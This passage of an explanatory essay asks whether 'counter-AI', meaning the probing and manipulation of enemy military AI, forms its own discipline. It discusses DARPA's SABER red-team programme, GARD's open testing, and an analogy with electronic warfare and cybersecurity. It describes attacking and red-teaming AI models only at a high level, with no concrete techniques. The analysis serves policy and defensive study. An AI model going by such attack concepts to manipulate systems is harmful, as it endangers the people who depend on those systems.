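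SABER's mixture of techniques from four fields supports this description. But many disciplines began as mixtures, so this doesn't settle whether counter-AI is a discipline. Better evidence would be that people trained in the combination can do things that separate experts working together cannot. DARPA hypothesizes that a red team with the combined techniques will assess battlefield AI better than a team without them. Even if the exercises confirm this, they will show only that the techniques are useful. To show that counter-AI needs its own specialists, DARPA would have to compare the combined team with experts from the four fields who had the same tools but had not trained in the combination.

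Cybersecurity is another possible model. In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Wendt points out that hackers and spammers at first beat almost every defence. Defenders never found a complete solution, but they gradually developed techniques that stop many attacks. Wendt expects the same for machine learning. Cybersecurity became a profession in this way, but Wendt uses "counter-adversarial" to mean defensive, so the comparison supports the case for AI security as a discipline more than the case for counter-AI.

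### The example of electronic warfare

Electronic warfare grew mainly out of countermeasures to radar and radio navigation in the Second World War. Bomber crews dropped chaff, and engineers built transmitters to drown out radar echoes. Radar designers responded by changing frequencies and learning to filter out the chaff. In 1942 the United States set up a laboratory at Harvard to work on such countermeasures. The contest continued after the war as armies acquired radar-guided missiles. Air forces trained specialist officers, bought aircraft designed for jamming and wrote doctrine for using them.

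American doctrine came to divide electronic warfare into attack, protection and support, where support means finding and identifying the enemy's signals. Counter-AI has similar parts. Probing a model resembles support, manipulating it resembles attack, and AI security provides the protection. Grouping all three in one field makes sense for electronic warfare because a designer of jammers needs to know how radars resist jamming. The same reasoning could justify teaching counter-AI and AI security together.

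But counter-AI lacks two advantages that helped electronic warfare develop. A radar must send out radio waves, so an aircraft can detect it, record its signal and often tell when it has begun to track a target. A camera with an AI model gives off no comparable signal. Radars also obey fixed physical laws, whereas a software update can change a model's weaknesses overnight.

Demand could make up for this. Air forces paid for electronic warfare because aircraft without it were more likely to be shot down. Armies will have a similar reason to train counter-AI specialists if drones that choose their own targets start to cause heavy losses. As long as people fly most drones, jamming the radio link may be the better investment.

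### What outsiders can't see

GARD and SABER took opposite approaches to secrecy. MeriTalk quotes GARD's manager arguing that cryptography improved because its researchers let other people try to break their work. SABER requires at least a Secret clearance for its exercises, and DARPA must approve anything its contractors want to publish. These rules help keep the results from an enemy, but they also stop university researchers from checking the results or building on them.

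More work may exist in secret. DARPA excluded techniques classified above Secret from SABER but invited bidders to mention their experience with them, which suggests that some companies have it. Section 6601 also lets the NSA issue its guidance in classified form. There is a precedent for such secrecy in cryptography. Mathematicians at GCHQ worked out the principles of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, before academics published the idea, but the British government didn't reveal this until 1997.

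A secret discipline of counter-AI, with its own courses and results, could therefore exist, but there is some evidence against it, at least in the US military. Bastian ran a classified programme and presumably knew of other classified work, but still told contractors in March 2025 that operational red-teaming of AI "does not exist".
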